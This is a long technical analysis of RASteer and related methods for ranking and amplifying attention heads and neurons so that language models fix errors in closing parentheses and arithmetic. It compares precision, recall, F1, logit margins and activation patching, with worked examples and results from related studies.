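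Algorithm 1 ignores every token except the right one and its three rivals. Suppose a head gives the right token a logit of −5, each rival −6, and the word "the" 10. The algorithm counts the head as correct, although the head mostly promotes "the". Accuracy therefore doesn't measure promotion, in the sense of giving a token a high logit. This isn't necessarily a defect, because amplifying the head would still widen the gap between the right token and its rivals, which are probably the main competition at the end of a line like this.

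### Algorithm 2: which tokens count as promoted

Algorithm 2 labels each token separately. A component promotes token $w$ if

$$\ell_w \;\ge\; \tau \cdot \max_{v\,\in\,V} \ell_v,$$

where $V$ is the whole vocabulary and $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Rai and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.5, so a token counts as promoted if its logit is at least half the component's largest. A component can promote all four parenthesis tokens on the same prompt, or none. The table applies both algorithms to some made-up outputs.

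| Right token | Highest wrong parenthesis token | Largest logit in vocabulary | Algorithm 1 | Promoted under Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 10 | correct | both |
| 7 | 8 | 10 | incorrect | both |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | correct | neither |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | correct | right token only |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | correct | right token only |

The last two rows get the same result although the logits differ by a factor of 100. Rai and colleagues describe the second test as a check on the absolute logit, but it only compares the logit with the component's own maximum. Multiplying an output by any positive number does not change the result of either test, which limits their use for choosing what to amplify. Doubling the output in the fourth row raises the right token's logit by 8, while doubling the output in the last row raises it by 0.08, which would rarely change the model's answer.

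Adding the same constant to every logit can also change Algorithm 2's result, even though the model's predictions stay the same. Algorithm 1 isn't affected because it only compares logits with each other, but Algorithm 2 uses a ratio, which the constant changes. *HookedTransformer*, in the TransformerLens library that Miller and colleagues used, has an option to centre the unembedding matrix by subtracting its mean. If the output in the first row has an average logit of 5 over the vocabulary, centring turns 8, 7 and 10 into 3, 2 and 5. Half the maximum is now 2.5, so the component promotes only the right token, where before it promoted both. Without centring, a component's logits can all be negative, in which case it promotes nothing, because half of a negative maximum is greater than the maximum. Anyone reproducing a ranking therefore has to know whether the matrix was centred and do the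 same.

Neither algorithm changes anything in the model, and both scores summarize direct contributions. Rai and colleagues defend this by noting that every computation must eventually reach the output through components that write there. But the scores credit only those components. If earlier heads count the parentheses and L30H0 only converts the count into a token, L30H0 gets a perfect score and the counting heads may get nothing.

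### Neurons and noisy promotion

The models have so many neurons that Rai and colleagues filter them before scoring. They follow an approach from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), in which Geva, Caciularu and colleagues split a feed-forward layer's output into the contributions of single parameter vectors and found that many of these contributions promote a recognisable concept. A neuron's vector $v_i$ is fixed, so one can project it onto the vocabulary without running a prompt. Rai and colleagues keep a neuron if at least one of the four parenthesis tokens is among the 50 tokens with the highest logits in this projection or the 50 with the lowest. The filter discards any neuron that affects all four tokens only moderately, even if it separates them well.

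The lowest 50 tokens are included because a neuron's coefficient can be negative, which reverses the order of the tokens. For example, the projection of neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama has `)` among its ten lowest tokens and `)))` and `))))` among its 50 highest. On prompts that need one parenthesis, the neuron's coefficient averages −1.04, so it raises `)`. On prompts that need four, the coefficient averages 1.29, so it raises `))))`.

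This also limits how many sub-tasks a neuron can get right. When its coefficient is positive, the parenthesis token with the highest value in the projection always ranks first, and when it is negative, the token with the lowest value does. The other two tokens can't rank first on any prompt, so apart from exact ties, a neuron can be accurate on at most two of the four sub-tasks. Attention heads don't have this limit because they can write a different vector for each prompt.

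Whenever neuron 11 raises `))))`, it also raises `)))`. Rai and colleagues call it noisy promotion when a component promotes the right token together with wrong ones. They introduce the term for neurons, whose fixed vectors make noisy promotion unavoidable, but also apply it to heads. Noisy promotion can still help the model if the component adds more to the right token than to the wrong ones.

### Precision and recall of a promotion

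Rai and colleagues use these labels to compute each component's precision and recall on each sub-task. For the one-parenthesis sub-task, half the prompts need `)` and the other half come in equal parts from the three other sub-tasks. Promoting `)` counts as a true positive on a prompt from the first half and a false positive on one from the second.

When a component promotes a wrong token, its precision therefore falls on a different sub-task from the prompt's. For example, if a component promotes both `)))` and `))))` on a prompt that needs `))))`, it gets a true positive on the four-parenthesis sub-task and a false positive on the three-parenthesis one. The false positive affects the component's overall score only when the researcher averages over all four sub-tasks.

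The choice between precision, recall and F1 can change the order of the components. For example, three heads might be scored on one sub-task with 60 positive and 60 negative prompts. Head A promotes the token on every prompt, Head B on 15 positives and no negatives, and Head C on 48 positives and 24 negatives.

| | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
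| Head A | 60 | 60 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Head B | 15 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Head C | 48 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The heads rank B, C, A by precision; A, C, B by recall; and C, A, B by F1. A researcher who can amplify only one head would choose a different one under each measure.

Head A's second place on F1 is somewhat suspect, because the head promotes the token regardless of the prompt. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier with no information about the examples maximises its expected F1 by labelling them all positive. On a balanced set, a head can reach 0.67 this way, compared with about 0.50 if it promoted the token on a random half of the prompts. An F1 below 0.67 doesn't show that a head is useless. Head B never promotes the token wrongly, but its F1 is only 0.40.

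Head A's score also depends on the balanced set. If $r$ is a component's recall, $f$ the share of negatives on which it promotes the token and $k$ the number of negatives per positive, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + fk}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + fk}.$$

If there were 180 negatives instead of 60 and the heads made errors at the same rates, precision would fall to 0.25 for A and 0.40 for C. Head B makes no false promotions, so its precision would stay the same.

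| | F1, 60 negatives | F1, 180 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Head B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Head C | 0.73 | 0.53 |

A and B are now tied, and B would overtake A with any more negatives. Three negatives per positive is a natural ratio for this task, since pooling equal numbers of prompts from the four sub-tasks would produce it. By balancing the set, Rai and colleagues made F1 more favourable to components that promote a token often. No ratio is correct in general, because real code has a different mix of cases, and most of its tokens aren't closing parentheses.

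### The effect of the threshold

Suppose that on every prompt in all four sub-tasks, a head gives the right token a logit of 8, each of the three wrong parenthesis tokens 7, and an unrelated token 10. At $\tau = 0.5$ the cut-off is 5, so the head promotes all four parenthesis tokens. Its recall is 1, its precision 0.50 and its F1 0.67 on each sub-task, like Head A. At $\tau = 0.75$ the cut-off is 7.5, so the head promotes only the right token and all three measures are 1. At $\tau = 0.85$ the cut-off is 8.5, so the head promotes none of the four and its recall is 0.

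The head's output is the same in all three cases, and Algorithm 1 gives it 100% on every sub-task. At the threshold Rai and colleagues chose, though, its scores don't distinguish it from a head that ignores the prompt. They found that hardly any components have high precision, but some of the others might look selective at a higher $\tau$. A component with low precision at 0.5 gives sizeable logits to tokens when they're wrong, and it may still give them larger logits when they're right.

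Raising $\tau$ never adds promotions, so recall stays the same or falls, but precision can rise or fall. For example, if a head gives a token a value of 7 when the token is correct and 8 when it is incorrect, with a maximum of 10 in both cases, then raising $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.75 removes all the true positives and keeps all the false positives.

Computing AUROC or average precision from the ratio $\ell_w / \max_v \ell_v$ would avoid the need to choose a threshold, provided the maximum is positive. The head with logits of 8 and 7 would have an AUROC of 1, because its ratio for a token is always higher when that token is right. A head that gave the same ratio on every prompt would get 0.5.

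### Combining the two algorithms

RASteer ranks components using both algorithms. It first sorts them by the number of sub-tasks on which they reach 70% accuracy under Algorithm 1. It then sorts components with the same number by their precision, recall or F1 under Algorithm 2, averaged over the four sub-tasks. Rai and colleagues tried all three measures and chose among them based on the model's accuracy after steering.

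The first sort ranks L30H0 above any head with a fixed preference, because such a head can pass on only one sub-task. It doesn't help rank the components that pass on exactly one. This group could contain a head that promotes all four parenthesis tokens on every prompt, always with `)` slightly ahead, and another that promotes `))))` whenever that is the correct token and otherwise promotes no parenthesis token. The first head has an F1 of 0.67 on every sub-task, and so an average of 0.67. The second has an F1 of 1 on one sub-task and 0 on the other three, for an average of 0.25. RASteer would amplify the first head before the second, even though the first head's direct contribution favours `)` over `))))` on the prompts where most of the seven models fail.

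## Ranking by precision, recall or F1: what the experiments found

RASteer can rank a head with a fixed preference above a more selective one, but amplifying its top-ranked heads greatly changed the models' answers. Rai and colleagues rank components by the number of sub-tasks on which they reach 70% accuracy, and use precision, recall or F1 only to break ties. They then scale up the top $k$ components by a factor $\alpha$ between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen for each model on the development prompts.

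They amplify the same components for all four sub-tasks, because a developer wouldn't know in advance how many parentheses the next line needs. For a similar reason, they scale the components at every token position, although the scores come only from the last position. Scaling at earlier positions changes what later heads read from those positions, and the ranking doesn't measure this effect.

### Accuracy after steering

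Rai and colleagues tested each sub-task on 150 new prompts, always taking the model's most likely token. The table shows how many attention heads, ranked by F1, they had to amplify to raise accuracy on the four-parenthesis sub-task to about 100%.

| Model | Accuracy before | Heads amplified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0% | not reached with 60 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0% | 10 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0% | 10 or fewer |
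| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 5 |
| Llama2-7b | 1% | 10 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 87% | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 83% | 5 |

(The figure for GPT-2 Medium is uncertain. Rai and colleagues write in their main results that it needed more than ten heads, but in a later analysis they amplify its top ten and report about 100%.)

GPT-2 XL also went from 0% to 100% on three parentheses with only five heads. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Accuracy on one and two parentheses started almost perfect and stayed that way.

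These jumps are less surprising because the prompts within a sub-task differ only in a three-digit number. If the wrong token outscores the right one by about the same amount on all of them, a value of $\alpha$ that corrects one prompt will correct nearly all of them. The 150 correct answers are therefore closer to one corrected error than to 150 independent successes. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic data may have exaggerated how well the method works.

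A ranking based on activation patching did about as well as RASteer in models with over a billion parameters and worse in smaller ones. The RASteer paper doesn't report a control with randomly chosen heads, which can change how a result is interpreted. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), choosing heads by a separation score gave no consistent advantage over choosing them at random, with 512 test problems per setting. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, however, steering a random half of the heads worked substantially worse in every setting than steering heads chosen by direct contribution, and made the output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering only the heads that the ranking had rejected was worse still. In the RASteer experiments on parentheses, the failure of the patching-based ranking in the smaller models suggests, though only indirectly, that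 amplifying an arbitrary set of 60 heads isn't enough.

### How much the choice of metric matters

F1 gave the best results overall, and Rai and colleagues report that recall did better than precision. They connect this to their finding that hardly any components have high precision, and conclude that the models rely more on noisy promotion than on selective components. The evidence for recall over precision is thin, though, because the appendix describes recall's advantage as slight and mentions it only for GPT-2 Large on four parentheses.

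The experiment also couldn't have revealed much difference between the metrics, because heads are grouped by sub-tasks before the metric ranks them. In GPT-2 XL, the appendix lists four heads that reach 70% accuracy on more than one sub-task, and these take the first four places under any metric. Amplifying five heads was enough to correct the model, so the metric could change only one of the five. In CodeLlama, at least four heads are in the top ten under any metric for the same reason.

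The choice of metric matters more in small models. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium each have only 12 heads that reach 70% on any sub-task, so when Rai and colleagues amplify 60 heads, the metric alone determines the other 48. Differences between metrics should therefore be clearest in these models.

F1 and recall may also produce similar rankings. If most components have a precision near 0.5, as a component that ignores the prompt does on the balanced training sets, then

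$$F_1 \approx \frac{2 \cdot 0.5 \cdot \text{recall}}{0.5 + \text{recall}},$$

which rises with recall. Sorting by F1 would then give nearly the same order as sorting by recall, except for the few components whose precision is unusual.

A better test would remove the grouping and rank all heads by each metric separately, with a random ranking for comparison. Rai and colleagues dropped the grouping only for arithmetic, where they ranked heads by recall alone.

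### Why amplifying a noisy head can help

Suppose the right token $t$ trails a rival $o$ by $D$ logits. Let $S$ be the set of amplified heads, and let $M$ be the amount by which their combined direct contribution favours $t$ over $o$:

$$M = \sum_{c \in S} h_c \cdot (u_t - u_o).$$

If the other components don't react, scaling the heads in $S$ by $\alpha$ changes the gap from $-D$ to

$$-D + (\alpha - 1)M.$$

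The right token overtakes the rival when $M$ is positive and

$$\alpha > 1 + \frac{D}{M}.$$

For example, if $D = 0.5$ and $M = 2$, any $\alpha$ above 1.25 is enough. With $\alpha$ limited to 2.0, $M$ must be greater than $D$.

The final normalisation can change the size of the gap but not its sign, apart from a small effect of the learned bias $\beta$. How later components react is a bigger problem, especially because RASteer may amplify heads in early layers.

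The condition depends on the sum over all the amplified heads, so a head can help even if it doesn't favour the right token on its own. In the made-up example below, the right token is `))))`.

| | `)` | `))` | `)))` | `))))` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Head 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

Each head gives its highest parenthesis logit to a wrong token, so Algorithm 1 counts all three as incorrect. But their combined logit for the right token is 5 higher than for each wrong token, because all three promote the right token and differ in which wrong tokens they promote. Scaling the heads by 1.5 would add 2.5 to each gap. A ranking by recall could find these heads, since each promotes the right token. RASteer might still place them near the bottom, because its first sort depends on accuracy under Algorithm 1.

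On this additive model, the obvious way to rank heads is by their mean margin, the average of $h_c \cdot (u_t - u_o)$ over the training prompts. The rival $o$ should be the token the whole model currently prefers. If that is `)))`, Heads 1 and 2 each have a margin of 3 and Head 3 has a margin of −1. Comparing each head's value for the right token with its own highest wrong value would give all three a margin of −1, which wouldn't show that they are useful together. Rai and colleagues don't report a ranking by mean margin, so it's unclear whether F1 would rank heads better.

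*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) uses the margin to select a layer for intervention. For eight cases in which a model miscounted a list, it projects the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks onto $u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}}$ and selects layer 62, the late layer whose feed-forward output most strongly favoured the wrong number. The same calculation would work for individual heads.

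There is also an upper limit on $\alpha$, because the same value is used for all the sub-tasks. Suppose the model already answers three-parenthesis prompts correctly, with a lead of $L$, but the amplified heads favour a wrong answer there by $N$. The model starts to get these prompts wrong when $\alpha$ exceeds $1 + L/N$. If $L = 1$ and $N = 2$, the limit is 1.5. With the lower limit of 1.25 from the earlier example, $\alpha$ must lie between 1.25 and 1.5. A suitable value existed for GPT-2 XL, which answered all four sub-tasks almost perfectly after steering.

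### Heads against neurons

Amplifying neurons worked far less well than amplifying heads. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying 60 neurons had no effect on accuracy for three parentheses, while amplifying five heads raised it from 0% to 100%. Results were similar for four parentheses in all the GPT-2 models. Rai and colleagues write that amplifying heads and neurons together did about as well as amplifying heads alone, although their appendix reports that the combination did better than either. They used only heads in their later experiments.

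Rai and colleagues attribute this to each neuron being accurate on only a few sub-tasks, and add that neurons may need to work with other components to affect the answer. The margin condition suggests that 60 neurons may also be too few. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads and about 307,000 neurons, if each feed-forward layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Five heads are about 0.4% of the heads, but 60 neurons are only 0.02% of the neurons. If the neurons' combined margin is smaller than $D$, doubling them can't change the answer, however reliable they are. Rai and colleagues could have tested this by amplifying enough neurons to match the combined margin of five heads.

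Feed-forward layers matter more for some other errors. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters that sometimes write a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, while computing determinants of 4×4 matrices or integrating by parts. The direct contributions to the wrong sign came mainly from a handful of late feed-forward layers. Switching off candidate attention heads one at a time reduced the wrong sign's lead by at most 0.46 logits. These experiments treat each feed-forward layer as a whole, so they don't show that a few individual neurons would be good targets.

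Agarwal and colleagues also describe an error whose margin was too large for the intervention to overcome. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the written sign led by a median of 17.8 logits on determinant errors. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the 15 layers that contributed most with those layers' average outputs, the lead fell by only 1.34 logits. Subtracting a direction associated with the minus sign from the residual stream changed 6 of 173 wrong minus signs on determinants and 4 of 108 on integration by parts. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same subtraction changed 21 of 26 on integration by parts. The researchers had located the layers that wrote the sign in both models, so finding the right components isn't enough if the lead is much larger than those components' effect on it.

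### The failure of GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small didn't reach high accuracy on four parentheses even when Rai and colleagues amplified 60 heads. They checked whether the model had too few accurate heads to amplify, but it has one head that reaches 70% accuracy on this sub-task, the same number as GPT-2 Medium, where the method succeeded. The F1 scores of the top 60 heads were also distributed similarly in the two models for both three and four parentheses. They conclude that some unexplored factor must be responsible.

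Neither check measures the margin. Two heads with the same F1 can favour the right token by very different amounts, and the number of accurate heads doesn't show how far the model is from the right answer. GPT-2 Small may have a larger $D$ than GPT-2 Medium, or its heads may have a smaller combined $M$. Rai and colleagues could calculate both from the outputs they already use to compute F1.

Model size may also contribute. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so 60 heads are 42% of the total, compared with 16% in GPT-2 Medium. Amplifying a large share of the components tends to amplify the model's existing answer, even when it is wrong. If every contribution to the final sum doubles, a gap of $-D$ becomes $-2D$ and the wrong token still scores higher. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because smaller values of $k$ didn't work for GPT-2 Small either.

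### Arithmetic

Rai and colleagues also tried the method on arithmetic with GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9b and Llama3-8b. Each prompt consists of two numbers, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign. The numbers and the answer lie between 0 and 500 so that the answer is a single token. There are no sub-tasks to group by, so they used Algorithm 2 to rank the heads by recall alone on 750 training prompts. They then amplified the top 30 heads.

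| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 17.50% → 17.50% | 19.66% → 23.66% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 25.41% → 31.66% | 0.00% → 2.50% | 14.41% → 34.66% | 19.91% → 34.75% |
| Llama3-8b | 82.33% → 84.33% | 87.91% → 88.00% | 74.08% → 80.08% | 78.16% → 79.91% |

Only Pythia's multiplication and division improved by more than ten percentage points. Five heads had completely corrected GPT-2 XL's errors on parentheses, but its arithmetic improved only on division, by four points. Llama3-8b gained six points on multiplication and at most two on each of the other operations.

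(The size of the test set is unclear. Rai and colleagues give it as 350 prompts, but 17.50% of 350 is 61.25. All the percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 1,200. If that is the right number, Llama3-8b's improvement on subtraction is a single prompt.)

The margin condition helps explain why arithmetic was harder. The right token has three main wrong alternatives on parentheses but may have hundreds on arithmetic, and the amplified heads have to raise it above all of them. If the heads only indicate that the answer is a number of roughly the right size, they raise many wrong answers too, and scaling the heads can't single out the right one.

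Recall doesn't penalise such heads. Pythia's large gains show that the 30 heads promoted the right product or quotient on many prompts, but precision or F1 might have selected better ones. Rai and colleagues chose recall because they saw similar noisy promotion in arithmetic, and report no results with the other metrics.

### Keeping only the heads that support one answer

In another setting, removing noisy heads improved the results. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four models on texts that contain contradictory facts. One dataset describes fictional people, some of whom have two biographies that conflict, for example about which university they attended. The other contains real facts that have changed or are disputed, alongside altered versions. When a model answered a prompt with one of the two conflicting facts, the researchers tried to make it give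 the other.

For each prompt, the researchers selected the 30 heads with the largest direct contributions to each answer. They then dropped from the selection any heads that contributed strongly to both answers, which left between 5 and 14 heads on average, depending on the model and dataset. JUICE (Just Run Twice) records the outputs of the heads that support the desired answer in a first run, then multiplies these outputs by 5 and inserts them in a second run. The table shows how often this changed the answer as intended.

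| Model | Fictional, all 30 heads | Fictional, filtered | Real, all 30 heads | Real, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.0% | 98.3% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.5% | 98.8% | 57.3% | 73.2% |
| OPT-2.7B | 99.4% | 99.8% | 68.4% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.9% | 97.0% | 48.3% | 55.5% |

Filtering helped in seven cases and made no difference in the eighth. The margin condition can reconcile this with the advantage of recall over precision on parentheses. Suppose a shared head adds 2.0 to the desired answer's logit and 2.5 to the other answer's. Multiplying its output by 5 adds another 8 and 10, so the desired answer falls a further 2 logits behind. With a factor of 1.5, it would fall only 0.25 further behind. Noisy heads that favor the wrong answer therefore do much more damage at the strength Pham and colleagues used than within RASteer's range.

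The filter is a rough substitute for the margin. It removes shared heads that favour the desired answer and would have helped, as well as harmful ones. Ranking by margin would remove only the harmful ones.

The improvement may also come from the filtered sets being smaller. Multiplying 30 heads by 5 disturbs the model far more than multiplying 7 heads by 5, and Pham and colleagues report no JUICE experiment with an unfiltered set of the same size. They also select heads separately for each prompt, knowing both possible answers. RASteer has to use one set of heads for all prompts, so it can't exclude a head just because it supports the wrong answer on one of them.

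Filtering was less useful for other interventions. When Pham and colleagues set the heads supporting the unwanted answer to zero, filtering raised the success rate for all four models on the fictional facts but lowered it for all four on the real ones. When they patched in activations from another prompt or from a model trained without the contradictions, filtering lowered the success rate in ten of twelve comparisons. They suggest that patching needs a broader set of heads to reconstruct the desired answer, including some that the filter removes.

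### Similar heads in newer models

Noisy promotion also occurs in newer models on longer tasks. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B on seven tasks that require many reasoning steps. They looked for heads that write the answer into the residual stream and examined them at the tokens where the models typically make mistakes. On a parity task with Qwen2.5-7B, six of the ten most important heads were the same for right and wrong predictions. In the readouts of two of these heads on prompts the model got wrong, the wrong token ranked 2.47 on average and the right one 4.33.

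These heads would probably have high recall, because they promote the right token even on prompts the model gets wrong. But on average they rank the wrong token higher on those prompts, so amplifying them could easily make the mistakes worse. The researchers instead switched off heads that mostly sit in earlier layers and seemed to cause the wrong predictions. Switching off any one of four such heads raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6 on the prompts the model had got wrong.

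They built this into a method that intervenes when the model is uncertain about the next token. A small trained model, the selector, proposes three heads from a fixed list, and the method switches each off in turn and takes a majority vote on the answer. Average accuracy over the seven tasks rose from 41.7% to 48.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 80.5% to 82.1% for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, the trained selector did better than a random one on the three tasks used to compare them. The random selector also chose from a list of heads already known to cause errors, so the comparison mainly tests the choice of head for each prompt.

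## Reliability scores compared with measured causal effects

RASteer ranks attention heads by their direct contributions during ordinary runs, then amplifies the top-ranked ones without first measuring what happens when any one head changes. The researcher learns whether those heads were a good choice only after amplifying them. A researcher could also rank the same heads by how well their activations detect something in the input, or by how much patching them changes the model's output.

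| Ranking | What the researcher measures | What the ranking can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the activation differs between inputs with and without a concept | Whether later components use the difference |
| Direct contribution | Whether the component's own output favours the right token | Influence through later components |
| Patching effect | How much the output changes when an activation from another prompt replaces the component's own | Components whose work others can take over |

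The same head can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. Suppose an early head carries the number of open parentheses to the last position, where a later head converts it into a token. The early head is an excellent detector because its output differs clearly between prompts that need two parentheses and prompts that need three. Its direct contribution may not favour any parenthesis token, yet patching the head ruins the answer. Even with all these results, a developer wouldn't know the effect of doubling the head's output. The later head might give the right token a higher probability, or it might treat three open parentheses as four.

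### A ranking built by patching

To build a ranking by patching, Rai and colleagues took prompts that the model completed correctly and replaced an opening parenthesis in each with a token for two, so that the right answer changed. They then patched each head's output from the altered prompt into a run on the original one and recorded the next-token probabilities. If $r$ is the right token for the original prompt and $r'$ the right token for the altered one, the head's score is

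$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P_{\text{patched}}(r') - P_{\text{clean}}(r')}{P_{\text{clean}}(r')} + \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(r) - P_{\text{patched}}(r)}{P_{\text{patched}}(r)}\right].$$

They averaged this score over the sub-tasks and amplified the top heads, as they did with RASteer's top heads. They had also tried a form of attribution patching, but the circuits it found didn't account for enough of the model's behaviour.

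Both terms are relative changes, so the score gives a lot of weight to prompts where the rival token starts near zero. For example, on an easy prompt, patching a head might raise the rival from 0.1% to 1% and lower the right token from 99% to 98%, for a score of 4.5. On a harder prompt, patching another head might raise the rival from 10% to 45% and lower the right token from 85% to 50%. This head scores only 2.1, although it affects the answer far more. Averaging over sub-tasks could therefore favour heads that matter where the model is already confident. In the smaller GPT-2 models, those are probably the sub-tasks with one and two parentheses, which need no correction.

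In the four models with over a billion parameters, this ranking improved accuracy about as much as RASteer did. In GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, amplifying up to 60 heads from the ranking didn't improve accuracy on the four-parenthesis sub-task. Rai and colleagues also report that performance declined as they amplified more heads. The decline must have been on another sub-task, presumably three parentheses, because these models started at 0% on four.

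The two methods chose some of the same heads. For five of the models, Rai and colleagues took the smallest set of RASteer heads that corrected the model (five or ten heads) and checked how many were also among the top heads by patching. The overlap ranged from 20% to 100%. Some overlap would occur by chance, since a random list of 60 heads would contain, on average, about 16% of a given set in GPT-2 Medium and about 6% in CodeLlama.

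Five heads from either ranking were enough to correct CodeLlama, and the two sets shared three heads. Amplifying only those three also gave about 100% accuracy. The same test worked in Llama 2 but failed in Pythia, where the heads outside the overlap were enough by themselves. The Llama 2 result is the most convincing because that model started at 1% accuracy on four parentheses, whereas CodeLlama started at 87%.

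Rai and colleagues suspected that patching fails in small models because it also selects heads that do intermediate work, such as moving information between tokens. They tested this in GPT-2 Medium, where amplifying RASteer's top ten heads gives about 100% accuracy on four parentheses. When they also amplified five heads that patching had identified at positions before the last one, where a head can't affect the output directly, accuracy fell to 4%. With ten such heads, it fell to nearly zero.

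This is good evidence that a head can be important for a task and still be a bad choice for amplification. The number of heads can't explain the drop, because amplifying 60 heads from RASteer's ranking leaves GPT-2 Medium at about 100%. However, Rai and colleagues don't report trying a smaller multiplier for the added heads, so these heads may be unsuitable only at the strength that worked for the others.

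Amplifying an early head could do damage by distorting the attention weights of later heads. A later head computes a score for each position and passes the scores through a softmax to get its attention weights. Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If amplification upstream doubles both scores, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the later head reads much less from the second position. Patching wouldn't reveal this, because it replaces the early head's output with another output of normal size.

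### Was the comparison fair?

The patching ranking was based on less information than RASteer's. Rai and colleagues patched only prompts that the model got right, so they couldn't apply the method to sub-tasks the model always failed. They have no four-parenthesis circuit for any GPT-2 model or for Llama 2, and no three-parenthesis circuit for GPT-2 XL. RASteer used labelled prompts from all four sub-tasks, whether or not the model could solve them.

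| Model | Sub-tasks behind the patching ranking | Patching ranking helped on four parentheses | RASteer helped on four parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | one to three | no | not to high accuracy |
| GPT-2 Medium | one to three | no | yes |
| GPT-2 Large | one to three | no | yes |
| GPT-2 XL | one and two | yes | yes |
| Llama2-7b | one to three | yes | yes |
| CodeLlama-7b | all four | yes | yes |
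| Pythia-6.9b | all four | yes | yes |

This gave RASteer an advantage on the sub-task where most models fail, but the missing circuits can't fully explain the results. GPT-2 XL had the least patching data of any model, and its patching ranking still worked. The patching rankings for GPT-2 Medium and Large did not work, even though those models had circuits for one more sub-task.

GPT-2 Medium and Large are the only models in which RASteer clearly succeeded and patching clearly failed on four parentheses. RASteer outperformed the baseline in both, but two closely related models aren't enough to establish that reliability scores are generally better than causal effects for choosing heads.

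The circuits suggest another possible reason for the failures. Rai and colleagues kept all feed-forward layers and looked for the smallest set of heads that could reproduce at least 90% of the model's score for the right token, after normalisation. They counted a head at each token position separately. For three parentheses, Llama 2 needed 50 of these head-position pairs, while GPT-2 Medium needed 3,454 and GPT-2 Large 6,748. If the effect is spread over thousands of pairs, the top 60 heads may account for little of it. But GPT-2 XL needed 8,179 pairs for two parentheses, so this explanation isn't complete either.

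Both methods also amplify a head at every position, even though it may matter only at the innermost open parenthesis. RASteer's scores at least measure the head at the position where the model makes its prediction.

A fairer causal ranking would measure the effect of the intervention itself. For example, a researcher could multiply one head's output by 1.5 on a four-parenthesis prompt and record how the gap between `))))` and the model's top-ranked token changes. The gap exists even when the model's answer is wrong, so the test wouldn't require prompts that the model answers correctly. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, and testing each on 350 prompts would take 134,400 runs, which is manageable for a model of that size. The ranking would include each head's influence on later components and penalise heads that become harmful when amplified. Rai and colleagues don't report such a test.

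Tests of function vectors on more models also suggest that heads chosen by patching don't always steer a model well. To build a function vector, a researcher shows a model several examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, uses patching to find the heads that carry the task, and adds up their average outputs. Adding this vector to the residual stream should make the model do the task without examples. In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva and colleagues tested this and two other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. The failures could come from the choice of heads, the way the method combines their outputs, or both, but they show that it is risky to generalise from a few models.

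### When a good detector has a causal effect

Some of the clearest comparisons between detection and causal effect come from studies of neurons. Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of what each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL responds to, such as "days of the week". They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* by observing the neurons and by intervening on them.

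For the observations, Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 with a GPT-4 score of at least 0.8. They collected sentences that contained the described concept and sentences on which the neuron was active, and checked how often the two coincided. The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for randomly paired descriptions. They treated the description as the classifier and the neuron's response as the truth. If we treat the neuron as the detector instead, its mean precision was 0.50 and its mean recall 0.64. Within this group, the correlation between GPT-4's score and F1 was −0.1, so a higher score didn't indicate a better description.

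For the interventions, Huang and colleagues used tasks whose answers depend on the concept. For example, a model given "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They swapped the activations of increasing shares of the neurons, ranked at random, by GPT-4's score, or by how strongly their activations correlated with the relevant tokens. They measured the causal effect as the proportion of swaps that produced the expected answer.

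Ranking by GPT-4's score did about as well as random ranking on most tasks, with numbers as the exception. Ranking by activation correlation did much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. Neurons in the middle and later layers had an effect only when the researchers swapped them across several consecutive layers, and no single neuron was enough to change the answer in any task they tried.

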